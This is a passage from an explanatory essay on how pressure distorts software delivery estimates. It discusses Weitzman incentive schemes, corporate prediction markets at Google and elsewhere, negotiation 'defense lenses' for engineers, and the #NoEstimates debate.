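An honest forecast earns the largest bonus on average, but only by a small margin. The bonus is equivalent to paying $200 for each week sooner the work finishes and deducting a multiple of the pinball loss, so it discourages padding as weakly as that score does. It rewards both speed and accuracy, as the more successful of the Sydney bonuses did.

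Weitzman recommends setting the payments in proportion to what each outcome is worth. For a delivery date, β would reflect the value of a week the company can plan on, α the value of a week's early surprise and γ the cost of a week's unexpected delay. If an early surprise is worth nothing, the engineer chooses a date with a 1 − β/γ chance of being met, which is the percentile the manager would have chosen.

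The scheme has several weaknesses:

- **Next year's target.** If managers base the next proposal on this year's answer, padding pays twice. Suppose the engineer expects a similar job next, and the manager will move its proposed date by a quarter of a week for each week stated now. The best date to state rises from the P80 to the P90. If the manager moves it by more than half a week, the engineer gains by padding without limit. The Soviet planners tried to prevent this by fixing the terms for five years, but few software managers could ignore what they had learned for that long. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, extended the analysis to two periods for this reason.
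- **Caution.** Someone who dislikes risk will state a later date than the formula gives, so the manager can't be sure which percentile the date represents.
- **Control over the outcome.** Suppose the engineer would rather make up a week's delay by working evenings, at a personal cost equivalent to $400, than lose $600. The best date to state is then 12.4 weeks, which has only a 67% chance of holding without the extra work, and the engineer always meets it. Weitzman counts this as an advantage because planners can rely on the target. But his model assumes that the product stays the same. In software, it may be easier to test less than to work evenings.
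- **Cost.** Small payments can produce honest answers, but they may not produce the right amount of effort. For that, Weitzman's payments have to equal the company's real gains and losses. A contractor might accept a deduction of $25,000 for each week of delay, but an employee won't.

The scheme is probably better used with a contractor. Weitzman suggests using it for government projects in which the firm knows the likely cost better than its customer does. He offers no evidence that it worked in Soviet factories, and mentions reports that some had trouble understanding it.

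### Ask people who don't own the date

A prediction market lets people bet on an outcome by trading a security that pays, for example, $1 if a project finishes on time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies roughly a 60% chance. Colleagues who know a project is in trouble can profit from selling, without having to tell its manager.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) traces the research on company prediction markets back to a 1998 report by Gerhard Ortner on markets about project deadlines at Siemens. The study covers markets at Google, Ford and the basic materials producer Koch Industries. At Google, 1,465 employees traded in 270 markets between 2005 and 2007. Many of these markets were about the company's quarterly goals, such as whether Gmail would have a chat feature by the end of the quarter. Prizes worth $10,000 a quarter were awarded by raffle.

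Prediction market prices were more accurate than expert forecasts at all three companies. Their average squared error was about 26% lower for car sales at Ford, 27% lower for demand at Google and 8% to 9% lower for economic figures at Koch. The Ford result could be due to chance, and none of these comparisons involved a deadline.

Google's prediction markets on deadlines were much too optimistic. The regression for 38 markets on project completion implies that when traders put the chance of finishing on time at 50%, the true chance was about 25%. Markets on product quality and demand showed no clear optimism. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet that it would go well, perhaps to impress management or perhaps because they believed it. Optimism across the markets also rose with Google's share price, which suggests that mood was partly responsible.

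Other employees corrected some of this optimism. Experienced engineers at headquarters tended to bet against the optimists and made money doing so. New employees were more optimistic, perhaps because they mistook goals for forecasts, even though Google advised setting goals that people would meet 65% of the time. By the end of the period, the optimism had largely disappeared from the markets as a whole.

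Traders' forecasts can also change the outcome. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. A senior manager brought up the bets at a company meeting and then changed the search, and Google filled the post that quarter. The hire was good for Google but would have made the traders' forecast look less accurate.

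Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or limited prediction markets after traders forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. The managers may have had some legitimate reasons, since news of a failing project can discourage staff or be inside information about the company's shares. Google kept its most financially sensitive goals out of its markets. It later started a new internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

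A market also needs enough traders. Koch managed with 57, but a 20-person company can't run one on every release. It could instead ask three engineers from other teams to write down a probability privately, then compare their forecasts with what happened. They would have less reason to please the project's manager, but they might overestimate how long the work will take, as the observers in Buehler's studies did.

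### Help engineers hold their ground

All the arrangements so far depend on managers changing how they ask. Matsubara and her colleagues, who had watched the Brazilian team cut its testing to make an estimate defensible, tried to help engineers directly. They adapted well-known negotiation methods into a set of "defense lenses", which are short prompts for someone under pressure to change an estimate. For example:

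| Lens | What the estimator does |
| --- | --- |
| Assert your estimate | Shows how the estimate serves everyone's interests, and what harm changing it would do |
| Pressuring forces | Finds out what the other person needs, beyond the date they are asking for |
| Candidate commitments | Offers a third option that serves both sides |
| Reality test | Asks what would happen if the estimate changed |
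| Choose your battles | Recognises when giving way would do no real harm |

In the Brazilian session, the tester could have asked the leader what would happen if the change broke the other system. The team could also have found out why the customer wanted the work sooner, and offered part of it on day eight and the rest after full testing. Either reply would have kept the four days of testing in the estimate.

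In *The best defense is a good defense* (2022), Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues first tried the lenses with five practitioners. Four estimated a project, and the fifth pressed them to commit to something their estimate didn't support. All four used "assert your estimate" and "candidate commitments". One of the least experienced said he was uncomfortable arguing with senior people and wanted ready-made sentences.

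The researchers then put the lenses into two interactive videos, lasting under half an hour in total. In an experiment reported in *Moving on from the software engineers' gambit* (Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2023), they randomly assigned practitioners either to watch the videos or to answer questions about pressure they had faced at work. Of the 45 who began, 32 finished, 16 in each group. Those who watched the videos rated themselves more likely to defend their estimates afterwards than beforehand. But they scored no higher than the other group, whose members may have been more willing to defend their estimates from the start.

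Both groups also chose how they would respond to five invented cases of pressure. The people who had watched the videos typically chose to defend the estimate in four cases and the others in three, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even this difference may overstate the benefit, because the videos had just shown similar cases and scored the viewers' answers, so the viewers knew which answers the researchers favoured. The researchers had not yet checked whether people defended their estimates at work.

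The training is cheap, and everyone who took it thought it would be useful. But the lenses don't help anyone judge whether an estimate is right. A developer can use them to defend a three-day estimate for a one-day task, and a manager who suspects this will keep pushing for a lower one.

### Stop estimating, or keep the deadline

Some developers think the pressure is unavoidable as long as anyone asks for estimates. Woody Zuill, a development manager at the irrigation company Hunter Industries, introduced the Twitter hashtag #NoEstimates in 2012. TechBeacon's *If #NoEstimates is the answer, what was the question?* explains that his in-house team got more done by working on the most important item until it was finished than by estimating it first. Neil Killick, another early supporter, argued that estimates create "an environment of fear" in which developers say what others want to hear, according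 to TechBeacon's *The #NoEstimates debate*.

Vasco Duarte, who wrote a book on #NoEstimates, still forecasts. In InfoQ's *Q&A with Vasco Duarte on the #NoEstimates Book*, he describes fixing a budget or a date and forecasting from throughput, as in the previous section but without the simulation. If the team can't finish all the remaining items in time, it discusses with the customer which ones to drop. One advantage is that managers have no estimate to press an engineer to lower. But a team under pressure can still raise its throughput by splitting the same work into smaller items.

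Duarte says this kind of forecasting can be nearly 100% accurate, but a similar method was much less accurate in the tests by Miranda and colleagues. Duarte also cites surveys showing that many projects run late, which is evidence that estimates are often wrong but not that teams do better without them. Jeffries, in *Some Thoughts on Estimation*, recalls no report of a team that tried the approach seriously and got into serious trouble. He allows that such reports may exist, though, and people seldom publicise their failures. McConnell, in *17 Theses on Software Estimation (Expanded)*, replies that developers who estimate badly should learn to do it better.

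Gergely Orosz, who worked at Skype and Uber, defends both estimates and deadlines in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Yes, You Should Estimate Software Projects*. Microsoft set the launch date of its Xbox One console using estimates from more than 100 teams, including his, and kept to it. Marketing, hardware and software couldn't have been ready together without a shared date. He adds that missing an estimate was rarely a problem if the team warned the business early enough to cut a feature, add people or move the date.

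The Xbox launch is weaker evidence for estimates than it looks. If 100 teams each had a 99% chance of finishing on time and their delays were independent, the chance of all 100 finishing on time was only 37%. The teams probably met the date because they could change what they delivered. Orosz's team dropped group video calls, and he says every fixed-deadline project he worked on shipped something different from the original plan.

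He also argues that deadlines focus people. His team spent the first 12 of its 16 months at what he calls a jog, building hidden jokes and a practice app that nobody used later. It produced about as much value in the last four months as in the first 12. This is one person's recollection, and some of the late progress must have depended on the earlier work. Orosz has also seen teams burn out from rushing from one deadline to the next.

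In practice, the two sides differ less than the hashtag implies. Duarte told InfoQ (2015) that his own team still worked to internal deadlines after it stopped estimating. Both he and Orosz fix the date and let the features change. They disagree about whether engineers should say beforehand how much will fit, and the answer depends on who else needs to know. Zuill's team could start on the most important item, whereas Microsoft had to book factories and advertising a year ahead. Fowler, in *Purpose Of Estimation*, suggests judging an estimate by what people will use it for. By that test, a manager who would do the same thing whether the answer was March or May doesn't need an estimate.
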